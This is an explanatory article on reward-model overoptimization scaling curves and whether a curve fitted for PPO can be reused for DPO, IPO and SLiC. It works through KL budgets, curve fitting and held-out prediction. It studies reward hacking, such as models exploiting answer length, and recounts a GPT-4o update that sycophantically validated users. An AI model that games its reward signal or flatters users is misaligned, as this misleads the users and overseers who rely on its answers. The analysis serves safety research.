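# Reusing a fitted curve for a different training method in AI safety research

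## What a fitted curve is and what it means to reuse one

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted an existing equation to measurements from three methods of training language models, DPO, IPO and SLiC. Other researchers had chosen the equation two years earlier to describe a different method, PPO. It matched the new measurements well, which Rafailov and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

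AI safety researchers fit equations like this one because training a large model many times is expensive, and a curve fitted to a few runs gives an estimate for the runs nobody did. Reusing the equation for a new method saves even more work. The good match found in 2024 might mean only that DPO, IPO and SLiC also damage a model when pushed too far. Or it might support the much stronger conclusion that a limit worked out for PPO can protect a model trained with DPO.

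### Reward models and overoptimization

After a language model's initial training on text, developers commonly adjust it to people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single score. The usual method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. That chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 73 percent when A scores one point higher.

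The developers then train the language model to produce answers that get a high score, called the proxy reward. The gold reward stands for what they want, which is quality as people would judge it. Human judgments are expensive to collect in bulk, so experiments usually use a substitute for them as the gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the source of the PPO equation, used a large reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to reference summaries.

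Overoptimization means continuing to optimize the proxy reward when doing so lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the language model will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping. In *Lecture 9* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model does better on the proxy even on fresh examples, while the proxy no longer tracks what users want.

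OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, which it released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model validated nearly anything a user told it. Lambert recounts that the training used a reward model built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this signal outweighed the others. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in A/B tests preferred it. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

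The proxy reward keeps rising during such a failure, so it can't be used to detect it. Safety researchers want a curve for the gold reward because it could be. Gao and colleagues state the aim as predicting "how much a learned model can be safely optimized against". In practice, the prediction becomes a limit on training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a consensus recipe of keeping every trained model within a fixed "divergence budget" of the model it started from. The peak of a fitted curve is an obvious way to set that budget. If the curve was fitted to another training method, the budget may be so small that training stops while the gold reward is still improving, or so large that training continues after it starts to decline.

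### Distance from the starting model

The budget is an amount of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. To compute it, one samples answers from the trained model, divides each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the original, takes the logarithm of each ratio, and averages the results. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a model at first picks each of two answers half the time, and after training picks one of them 90 percent of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

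The horizontal axis of the curves is d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. Neither quantity measures the direction of the change, so two models at the same d may have little in common. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL divergence without changing either reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal.

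### The training methods

Best-of-n involves no training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger optimization. Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence is 0.19 nats when n is 2. It rises to 5.9 nats when n is 1,000, which makes d about 2.4.

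PPO, proximal policy optimization, changes the model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and the others less so. It holds each update close to the previous version of the model, then repeats the cycle with fresh answers. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence from the starting model times some strength λ. (Most papers write this strength as β, a letter that the fitted curves also use for something unrelated.)

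Direct alignment algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Maximizing reward minus the KL penalty has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/λ). Rearranging this solution gives the difference in reward between two answers in terms of the language model's probabilities. The algorithms therefore replace the reward difference with the preference margin m, which is λ times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, where an answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of its current probability divided by its original probability. Training lowers a loss that depends on m.

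DPO, IPO and SLiC differ only in that loss, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, show by writing all three in one framework. (The original SLiC also had a supervised term, which this comparison leaves out.)

| Method | Loss at margin m | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
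| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss always falls a little as the margin widens. SLiC's loss stops changing once the margin reaches 1, and IPO's loss rises beyond that point. The strength λ matters as much as the choice of loss. The margin is λ times the difference in log-probability changes, so a margin of 1 requires a difference of 10 when λ is 0.1 but only 2 when λ is 0.5. Smaller values of λ therefore tend to move the model further from its start, and training at several values gives points at several distances. None of these methods samples new answers from the model during training or uses a reward model to score them, as PPO does in every cycle.

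### Fitting a curve to measurements

In an invented example, four trained models lie at d = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their gold rewards, measured relative to the starting model's score, are 0.84, 1.20, 1.16 and 0.82. To fit a curve, a researcher first picks a functional form, which is an equation whose coefficients have not yet been set. Gao and colleagues picked the quadratic form R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n and the logarithmic form R(d) = d(α − β log d) for PPO, where α and β are the coefficients. Picking a form commits the researcher to little because, as *Process Modeling*, a chapter of NIST's engineering handbook, notes, a single form allows infinitely many coefficient values, each with its own predictions.

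The usual way to set the coefficients from the data is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. A residual is the measured value minus the curve's value at that point. For the quadratic form and the four invented points, least squares gives α = 1.0 and β = 0.2. The curve's values at those points are 0.80, 1.20, 1.20 and 0.80, so the residuals are 0.04, 0, −0.04 and 0.02. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, and a developer who trusted it would stop there.

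Two numbers commonly summarize the quality of a fit. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared residual. Here it is 0.03, so the curve typically misses by about 0.03 units of reward. R² is 1 minus the sum of the squared residuals divided by the sum of the squared differences between the data and their average. Here it is 1 − 0.0036/0.1235, or 0.97. An R² of 1 means that the curve passes through every point.

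MathWorks' *R-squared. Is Bigger Better?* warns that a high R² neither supports extrapolation nor shows that one model is preferable to another. Its example uses the thirteen US census counts from 1900 to 2020. A polynomial of degree 12 has thirteen coefficients, one for each count, so it can pass through all thirteen points and have a perfect R² whatever the population figures are. RMSE computed on the same points has the same weakness.

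### Four claims behind a reuse

Carrying a form over means using a functional form chosen on data from one training method to describe or predict another. Researchers who do this may be making quite different claims. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates two of them in discussing the 2022 curves. It says that the general pattern, in which a rising proxy comes to hide falling quality, transfers, but that the fitted curves depend on how the optimization is done. It helps to divide the claims further, because evidence for one can give almost no support to another.

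The weakest claim is that the new method's gold reward also rises and then falls. Supporting it requires no equation, only measurements on both sides of the peak, with enough repeated runs or test prompts to show that the drop is larger than the noise. The fall has to be measured because a flawed proxy doesn't always make quality fall. Whether it does depends on how the proxy's errors line up with the behavior that optimization favors, which may differ between training methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, goes too far in treating the fall as inevitable wherever the scoring system is flawed and training goes on long enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n can never do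 systematic harm with it.

A researcher may next claim that the same form, with refitted coefficients, summarizes the new data within the measured range. Small residuals support this claim if they show no pattern and the data points well outnumber the coefficients. A curve that runs too high at both ends and too low in the middle has the wrong shape, even if its residuals are small. The researcher also needs to compare other forms, because if another form with two coefficients fits as well, the data have not singled out the one carried over. If the claim holds, the researcher can use the curve to estimate values between measured points and locate a peak that lies among them. The claim only describes the data, so the same form could fit two training methods for unrelated reasons.

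Using a curve to predict outside the measured range requires much more evidence. With the four invented points, the logarithmic form fits somewhat worse than the quadratic, with an RMSE of 0.07 against 0.03, and someone with noisy data might accept either. At d = 6, the quadratic curve gives −1.2, far below the starting model, while the logarithmic curve gives 0.05, about level with it. Measurements between d = 1 and d = 4 can't directly check either value. A researcher can check them with a held-out prediction, which means fitting the curve to models at small d, writing down what it predicts at large d, and only then training and measuring the models there. The new measurements must play no part in choosing the form or fitting its coefficients. Safety work often needs to predict outside the measured range, because the purpose of a limit is to avoid having to train a damaged model to discover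 that it is damaged.

The strongest claim is that the coefficients carry over along with the form, so a developer could set a budget for a new method before running it. To test this, a developer would compare the curve, with α and β from the old method and no refitting, against measurements from the new one. Passing the test requires a horizontal axis that means the same thing for both methods, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. It also requires a common vertical scale. A coefficient fitted to reward-model scores has different units from one fitted to GPT-4 win rates, so the 2022 and 2024 values of α cannot be compared directly. The location of the peak is less sensitive to this because, in both forms, it depends only on the ratio of α to β, which doesn't change when every reward is multiplied by the same factor.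 A developer who needed only a stopping point could therefore rely on a shared ratio, but would have to test for it on the new method in the same way.

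## The two original curves, for best-of-n and for PPO

Both forms come from one set of experiments that Gao and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2022 to measure how the gold reward changes as optimization continues. They used a large reward model in place of human judges because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

### The experiment

The stand-in, whose scores served as the gold reward, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an earlier instruction-following model. GPT-3 series language models, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, set aside 10 percent to test the reward models, and trained the proxies on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion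 parameters, after the researchers dropped two smaller ones that did little better than chance.

In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, then scored the answers with the gold model. They shifted all scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. For PPO, they set the KL penalty to zero and tracked the gold score as the KL divergence grew during the run. For best-of-n, they drew a large pool of answers to each prompt and used it to calculate the expected result for every smaller n.

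One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer among 100 described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

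### Why the horizontal axis is a square root

Gao and colleagues adopted d, the square root of the KL divergence, from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Bai and colleagues reported that reward rose roughly in a straight line against d. Bai and colleagues reasoned that a small change to the model raises both the reward and d in proportion to the size of the change. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit.

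Mroueh (2024) proved a version of that guess in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. If the rewards of the starting model's answers have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no optimization method can raise the average reward by more than σ√2 times d. This makes αd a natural first term for both curves, but it doesn't determine the second term, which contains β and makes the gold reward turn down. The two curves differ in that second term, which Gao and colleagues had to find from their data.

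### The two forms and their peaks

For best-of-n, the form is R(d) = d(α − βd), or αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β). Putting this distance back into the equation gives a peak height of α²/(4β). (The caption of the plot of predicted best-of-n maxima in the 2022 paper prints α/2β, which is the peak's location.)

For PPO, the form is R(d) = d(α − β log d). Its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the curve peaks. The bracket equals β there, so the peak's height is β exp(α/β − 1).

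In each case, the two coefficients determine where the peak lies and how high it is, and the form determines the rest of the curve. Let u be the distance divided by the peak distance. The gold reward as a share of its peak is then u(2 − u) for the quadratic form and u(1 − log u) for the logarithmic form, whatever α and β are.

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Quadratic form (best-of-n) | Logarithmic form (PPO) |
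|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 3 | −3.00 | −0.30 |

The curves stay close until some way past the peak, then separate quickly. At twice the peak distance, the quadratic form predicts that the whole gain is gone, while the logarithmic form predicts that 61 percent of it remains. A developer who picked the wrong form could locate the peak correctly and still badly misjudge how much of the gain is lost by overshooting it.

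The peaks also respond differently to errors in the coefficients. In the quadratic form, raising α/β by 10 percent moves the peak 10 percent further out, which raises the KL budget by 21 percent. In the logarithmic form, the peak depends exponentially on the ratio. If α/β is 3, the peak lies at d = 7.4, a KL of 55 nats. Raising the ratio by 10 percent, to 3.3, moves the peak to d = 10 and nearly doubles the KL budget, to 99 nats.

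### How the coefficients changed with the reward model

Gao and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each proxy. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, they could use one value of α for every size and let only β vary. In both cases β fell as the proxy grew, so larger reward models could withstand more optimization. This regularity lets a researcher estimate the peak for a proxy of a size that nobody has trained.

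They found no such clean pattern when they varied the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues revisited this question in 2026 and found that the highest gold reward reached by best-of-n grows approximately with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With their smallest proxy, that formula had an R² of 0.992 and plain log M had 0.990, so those measurements barely distinguish the two formulas.

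In the 2022 paper, Gao and colleagues also interpret α and β. If a proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to this effect, and most of β to a different failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from and the proxy's scores stop tracking quality. A reader of their online summary doubted that the two effects separate so neatly. In reply, Gao and colleagues defended the separation for some cases of the noise effect and agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry". They proposed this interpretation after they had the two functional forms, and it does not imply either one.

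### Choosing the forms by trial

Gao and colleagues say they chose the forms by experiment, using all their curves for different reward model sizes and amounts of data. An appendix lists two alternatives they tried for PPO and rejected.

The first alternative was d(α − β log(1 + d)). Adding 1 inside the logarithm fixes a defect of the chosen form, whose slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted number would have added a third coefficient.

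The second was a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which also has a finite slope at the origin and needs a third coefficient. The best fits had small values of γ, for which d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d. The power law is then almost the same curve as the logarithmic form, with differently labeled coefficients, so the researchers could drop γ and lose little.

The infinite slope at the origin is still a fault. Under the chosen form, the average gain per unit of distance is α − β log d, which exceeds any fixed number once d is small enough. This contradicts Mroueh's limit wherever that limit applies. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the form probably fails near the origin. Their formula for repeated rounds of training has the same weakness because it applies the curve to shorter distances.

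The researchers found no equation for the proxy scores that they trusted outside the fitted range, though one might expect the proxy reward to be easier to describe than the gold reward because the optimizer raises it directly. For best-of-n, the proxy scores look like a straight line when plotted against d, but they bend slightly, and a straight line fitted them poorly. The researchers also tried the two gold-reward forms on the proxy scores. For both optimization methods, the curves fitted at low KL divergence were systematically too low at higher values.

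### An advance prediction for best-of-n

The study's strongest evidence concerns the quadratic form. Gao and colleagues chose this form when they had best-of-n results only up to n = 1,000. They then tested its predictions on held-out data by running a new experiment up to n = 60,000 and comparing the results with curves fitted to the earlier range.

The number 60,000 probably reflects earlier experience with reinforcement learning. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI blog post on the mathematics of best-of-n, reports that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. It estimates that best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to get that far.

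The prediction extended from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000. This 60-fold increase in n raises log n − (n − 1)/n from 5.9 to 10.0 nats, so d rises from 2.43 to 3.16, an increase of 30 percent.

Going much further would be impractical. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models and stopped at n = 12,500, where d is 2.9. Generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor.

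The severity of this test depends on where the peaks lay. If a peak fell at the edge of the earlier data, at d = 2.43, a quadratic and a logarithmic curve sharing that peak would fall to 91 and 96 percent of its height by d = 3.16, and only precise measurements could tell them apart. If the peak fell well inside the earlier range, the curves would differ much more by the end of the test, but the earlier data would already have shown some of that difference. Gao and colleagues plot the agreement but don't give the size of the errors, so it is hard to say which rival forms the test would have ruled out.

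The distances are also less certain than they look, because Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from n instead of measuring it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound, which is accurate when the model is unlikely to repeat an answer in n attempts. In their simplest counterexample, a model has only two equally likely answers, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. Long, varied answers seldom repeat, but a prompt with a short, obvious answer may produce many repeats in 60,000 attempts. The figure of 10 nats is therefore an upper bound, and the real extension in d may have been less than 30 percent.

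### A weaker test for PPO

Gao and colleagues also tested the logarithmic form by fitting α and β to the PPO data at low KL divergence, extending the curves to higher KL divergence, and comparing them with the measurements there. Those measurements did not affect the coefficients, but they had influenced the choice of form, because the researchers had experimented with the full PPO curves before settling on it.

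The researchers chose this form partly because it extrapolated well, and they rejected the version with log(1 + d) because it extrapolated worse. A form chosen this way will tend to do well when its extrapolation is tested on the same runs. The test shows that, given this form, the early part of a run contains useful information about the later part. To show that the form itself is predictive, the researchers would have needed new PPO runs that went further than the ones they used to choose it, as they had for best-of-n.

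In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues applied the logarithmic form to DPO, IPO and SLiC. It had described PPO results well, but even for PPO it had never successfully predicted results in advance.

### One change of optimizer, a different form

The best-of-n and PPO experiments used the same prompts, gold model and proxies. The main experiments also used the same starting model, so only the optimizer differed. Gao and colleagues write in the abstract that they found "a different functional form depending on the method of optimization". This is the study's most awkward result for anyone who wants to reuse a form with another training method, because the shape of the curve can't be a property of the reward model alone, or of overoptimization in general, if changing the optimizer changes it.

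The rejected power law gives some idea of how large the change was. With γ = 1, it is the quadratic form that worked for best-of-n. Fitting γ to the PPO data gave small values, which move the curve away from the quadratic. The power law could still serve as a common form for both methods, with γ at 1 for best-of-n and near 0 for PPO. But γ would then be one more number to measure for every new method, and it controls how fast the gold reward collapses after the peak. The paper doesn't report how much worse the rejected forms fitted, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

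The two methods also cover very different ranges of KL divergence. For best-of-n, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step builds on the previous one, and in these experiments the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n ended at 8.4 nats, while the PPO plots extend to 150, although they calculated KL divergence differently for the two methods. Best-of-n would need more than 10^65 samples to reach 150 nats, so nobody can check whether its quadratic decline would continue over most of PPO's range.

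When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike. This is reasonable, since both methods are raising the proxy score. But PPO at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n did. The plot suggests that only part of the disagreement between the two forms comes from how each method uses up KL divergence. Converting one curve into the other would also require an equation for the proxy score as a function of d, which the researchers had failed to find.

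### What the authors warned about

All the main experiments used the InstructGPT setting. Gao and colleagues wrote that confirming the results in other settings would be extremely valuable, but reported only that they had seen visually similar results on WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. The reproduction by Coste and colleagues, which they describe as qualitative, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a different family of language models, and proxies from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. It supports the claim that the gold reward can rise and then fall in another setting, but it does not test the two equations.

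Using a reward model as the gold standard also understates overoptimization. The published version of the 2022 paper adds that the method gives only a lower bound, and Gao and colleagues expect the underestimate to worsen as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The curves leave out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people really want, so a stopping point taken from even a perfectly fitted curve could come too late for human users.

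Some of the warnings concern PPO itself. Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings and acknowledged that other settings might produce different trends. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty did not change the relation between the gold score and the KL divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping early. In the online discussion, they said that they had seen other settings where this did not happen, and that they were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. The curve may therefore change even between two versions of PPO.

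Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a budget on a larger model, but two sizes can't establish a trend. The researchers also judged their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They advised caution in extrapolating from their results because more capable models might do so, and the curves could then break down.

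Gao and colleagues' list of future work includes studying other ways of optimizing against a reward signal, "either implicit or explicit", and categorizing the differences. They name other reinforcement learning algorithms and variants of best-of-n such as beam search, which builds an answer piece by piece and keeps the most promising partial versions. DPO, which has no separate reward model, did not yet exist, but it fits the description of an implicit method. Gao and colleagues left open the shape of the curve for methods of this kind.

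## The PPO curve applied to DPO, IPO and SLiC

Rafailov and colleagues trained many models with DPO, IPO and SLiC to see whether these methods overoptimize as PPO does. They then fitted the PPO curve to the results.

### The experiment

Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on the same summarization dataset, TL;DR, to produce a starting model. They then trained each starting model with DPO, IPO or SLiC on 92,000 pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one.

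For each loss and model size, the researchers used seven values of λ, the strength of the KL penalty built into the loss, for a total of 63 training runs. Each run lasted one epoch (one pass through the data), or roughly 720 updates of 128 pairs each. The researchers also evaluated four evenly spaced checkpoints from the middle of each run. Each combination of loss and model size therefore gives 35 data points, seven from finished models and 28 from checkpoints.

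Every model summarized the same 256 posts, none of which it had trained on. GPT-4 compared each summary with the dataset's reference summary, with the two in random order to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Each model's win rate, the share of these comparisons it won, replaced the gold reward.

In the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, a single gold model both labeled the training comparisons and scored the results, whereas here people labeled the comparisons and GPT-4 scored the results. If GPT-4 and the labelers disagree about what makes a good summary, a model's win rate could fall even if it learned the labelers' preferences perfectly, so some of any measured decline might come from that disagreement.

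### The rise and fall

For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a small λ, which lets the model move further, mostly did best at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through the data (about 180 updates). After that, their win rates dropped while the KL divergence kept growing, so a developer who trained on the full dataset once would have gone far past the peak.

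The size of the decline varied with model size and training method. At the same λ, the 1B models reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO generally moved the model less and overoptimized less, and with the 6.9B model it showed little or no decline. The 6.9B IPO runs therefore provide almost no data for estimating β, the coefficient that makes the fitted curve turn down.

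Changing the loss within DPO also changed the curve relating KL divergence to win rate. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8B model with an added correction that discourages long answers, since DPO tends to exploit length. The corrected version did worse than standard DPO at small KL divergences and still overoptimized, perhaps more than standard DPO did. So coefficients fitted to one version of DPO may be wrong for another.

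The rise and fall also occurs with models other than Pythia and data other than Reddit posts. In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues show it for Gemma2-2b, an open model from Google, trained with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which measured DPO models at four values of λ on Anthropic's dataset, describes humped curves as common among direct alignment algorithms. These results are good support, independent of any equation, for the weakest claim that someone reusing a curve can make.

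### Two rival curves

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the logarithmic form, d(α − β log d), to the win rates. Its RMSE was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

The quadratic in KL divergence was a weak rival. The KL divergence is d², so this quadratic contains d² and d⁴ but no term in d. Its slope is therefore zero at the starting model, and it rises slowly at first. If it starts at zero, it reaches only 44 percent of its peak height at half the peak distance, compared with 75 percent for the quadratic form and 85 percent for the logarithmic form. Bai and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that reward rises roughly in a straight line against d. Beating a curve that can't do this is a reason to put d on the horizontal axis, but gives little reason to prefer a logarithm in the equation.

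More importantly, the paper reports that "a quadratic fit between d and winrates yields a similar error". Apart from a possible added constant, this is the form that Gao and colleagues had fitted to best-of-n. The DPO, IPO and SLiC data therefore matched the best-of-n curve about as well as they matched the logarithmic PPO curve. The data support the claim that the logarithmic form can summarize these methods within the measured range, but they give no reason to think the methods resemble PPO more than best-of-n.

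The two forms diverge quickly past the peak, so the difference matters to a developer who overshoots it. With only seven finished models at each size, both forms can easily fit the data equally well and still give different predictions past the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the second rival, because without it a reader would know only that the PPO curve had halved the error. But they give no RMSE values, and they don't state whether the comparison covers only the finished models or the checkpoints as well. They also report no held-out prediction, so the paper doesn't test either curve beyond the points used to fit it.

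Later theory gives the quadratic some independent support. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) analyzes an optimizer that multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its proxy score, the same form as the exact solution behind DPO. Near the starting model, the average quality is then Q + Ad + Bd², plus an error of order d³. This is the best-of-n form with an intercept Q, the starting model's quality. The coefficient A measures how well the proxy and the true quality line up. The derivation holds only for small d, so it can't establish the shape of the curve at or beyond a distant peak.

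### A win rate doesn't start at zero

The logarithmic form equals zero at d = 0 for any α and β. This suited the 2022 scores, which Gao and colleagues had centered on the starting model, but it doesn't suit win rates. The starting model has already learned to summarize Reddit posts, so it will win some comparisons with the reference summaries, and its win rate will be above zero.

A researcher can deal with this by adding an intercept to the equation or subtracting the starting model's win rate from the data. Rafailov and colleagues print the equation without an intercept and mention neither remedy.

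Leaving out the intercept can make the wrong form fit better. As an invented example, suppose the true win rate is 0.35 + 0.1d − 0.01d², so that the starting model wins 35 percent of the time and the win rate peaks at 60 percent when d is 5. A researcher measures it without noise at each whole number d from 2 to 8, and fits both 2022 forms with no intercept. The RMSE is 1.4 percentage points for the logarithmic form and 5.3 points for the quadratic form, although the data came from a quadratic.

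The logarithmic form fits better here because its infinite slope at the origin lets it rise from zero to the level of the data before the first measurement. The quadratic fits these points exactly once it has an intercept.

In the actual study the two errors were similar, which suggests that at least the quadratic had an intercept. If only the quadratic had one, it had three coefficients to the logarithmic form's two, and the similar errors would slightly favor the logarithmic form. If both had one, the comparison was even. Reporting the intercepts, or stating that there were none, would settle the matter, and anyone who wants to reuse the fitted α and β needs that information.

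### A win rate has limits

A win rate must stay between 0 and 1, while a reward can fall without limit. The two are often related by the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a chance of winning. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) defines win probability this way, as σ of the trained model's reward minus a competitor's. If the gold reward follows the logarithmic form exactly, a win rate calculated from it this way won't follow that form.

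Suppose the gold reward is R = d(2 − log d) and the reference summary scores 1 point more than the starting model. The win rate is then W = σ(R − 1), which is 0.269 at the start.

A simple test of the logarithmic form is to subtract the starting value, if there is one, and divide by d. The result should be α − β log d, which falls by the same amount every time d doubles.

| d | Gold reward R | R/d | Win rate W | (W − 0.269)/d |
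|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.000 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 2.61 | 1.307 | 0.834 | 0.282 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 0.614 | 0.811 | 0.135 |
| 8 | −0.64 | −0.079 | 0.163 | −0.013 |
| 16 | −12.36 | −0.773 | 0.000 | −0.017 |

For the gold reward, each doubling lowers the ratio by 0.69. For the win rate, the successive drops are 0.18, 0.15, 0.15 and less than 0.01. The last drop is small because the win rate has reached zero and can't fall further, while the reward can. A logarithmic curve that had the correct starting value and passed through the win rates at d = 4 and d = 8 would predict a win rate of about −230 percent at d = 16.

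The distortion is much milder when the win rate stays near the middle of its range, where the logistic function is almost straight. With α and β half as large, the win rate starts at 0.27, rises to a peak near 0.59 and falls to 0.21 at d = 8, and the first three drops are 0.077, 0.082 and 0.079. Few experiments could detect the distortion over that range. So if the gold reward behind the 2024 data did follow the PPO curve, we would expect a good fit to moderate win rates. A quadratic in d would also roughly keep its shape.

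Changing the outcome does not move the peak in this example, because a logistic function rises whenever its input rises. In practice, a win rate is an average over many prompts, and this can move the peak. For example, a model might tie with the reference on all prompts, and further training might then raise its reward by 10 points on one prompt in ten and lower it by half a point on the other nine. The average reward would rise by 0.55 points, but the win rate would fall from 50 to 44 percent, because the large gain can turn only one prompt in ten into a near-certain win, while the small losses lower the chance of winning on the other nine. A stopping point chosen for win rate would come earlier here than one chosen for average reward.

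### Points from separate runs

The 2022 PPO curves describe what happens as a single run continues. The 2024 study fits its curve to the finished models from separate runs, each with its own λ.

A developer who has fixed λ needs the curve along a run to decide when to stop, while one who always trains for one epoch needs the curve across finished models to choose λ. The two curves would coincide if the win rate depended only on d.

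Gao and colleagues found that PPO runs with different KL penalties fell close to a single curve in d, though not under all settings. This may not hold for DPO, because λ also sets how large a change in log-probabilities the loss requires for each preference pair. A model stopped early with a small λ and a model that finished training with a large λ could reach the same d but have learned different things from the data. If their win rates differ, no function of d alone can fit both.

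Rafailov and colleagues plot the finished models with and without the checkpoints, and fit curves in both cases. They do not report whether models at equal distances had equal win rates. The existing measurements are enough to check this without further training.

### One model in two roles

Rafailov and colleagues repeat the 2022 paper's claim that α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data, but in DPO, IPO and SLiC the language model acts as its own reward model.

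The strong effect of model size in their results is therefore hard to compare with anything in the earlier study. Going from 1B to 6.9B parameters enlarges both the model that writes the summaries and the implicit reward model, so the experiment can't show whether the smaller decline at 6.9B corresponds to the lower β that Gao and colleagues found for larger proxies or has another cause.

Because direct alignment algorithms have no separate proxy score, the results also can't be plotted against one, which had made best-of-n and PPO look more alike in 2022. The nearest substitutes are the training loss and the implicit reward's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks the preferred answer higher, but neither tracked the win rate well. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, which disappeared when the researchers looked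 at each model size separately. The researchers attribute the overoptimization to training losses that many different models can minimize, including some that favor answers unlike any in the data.

### The same form on another axis

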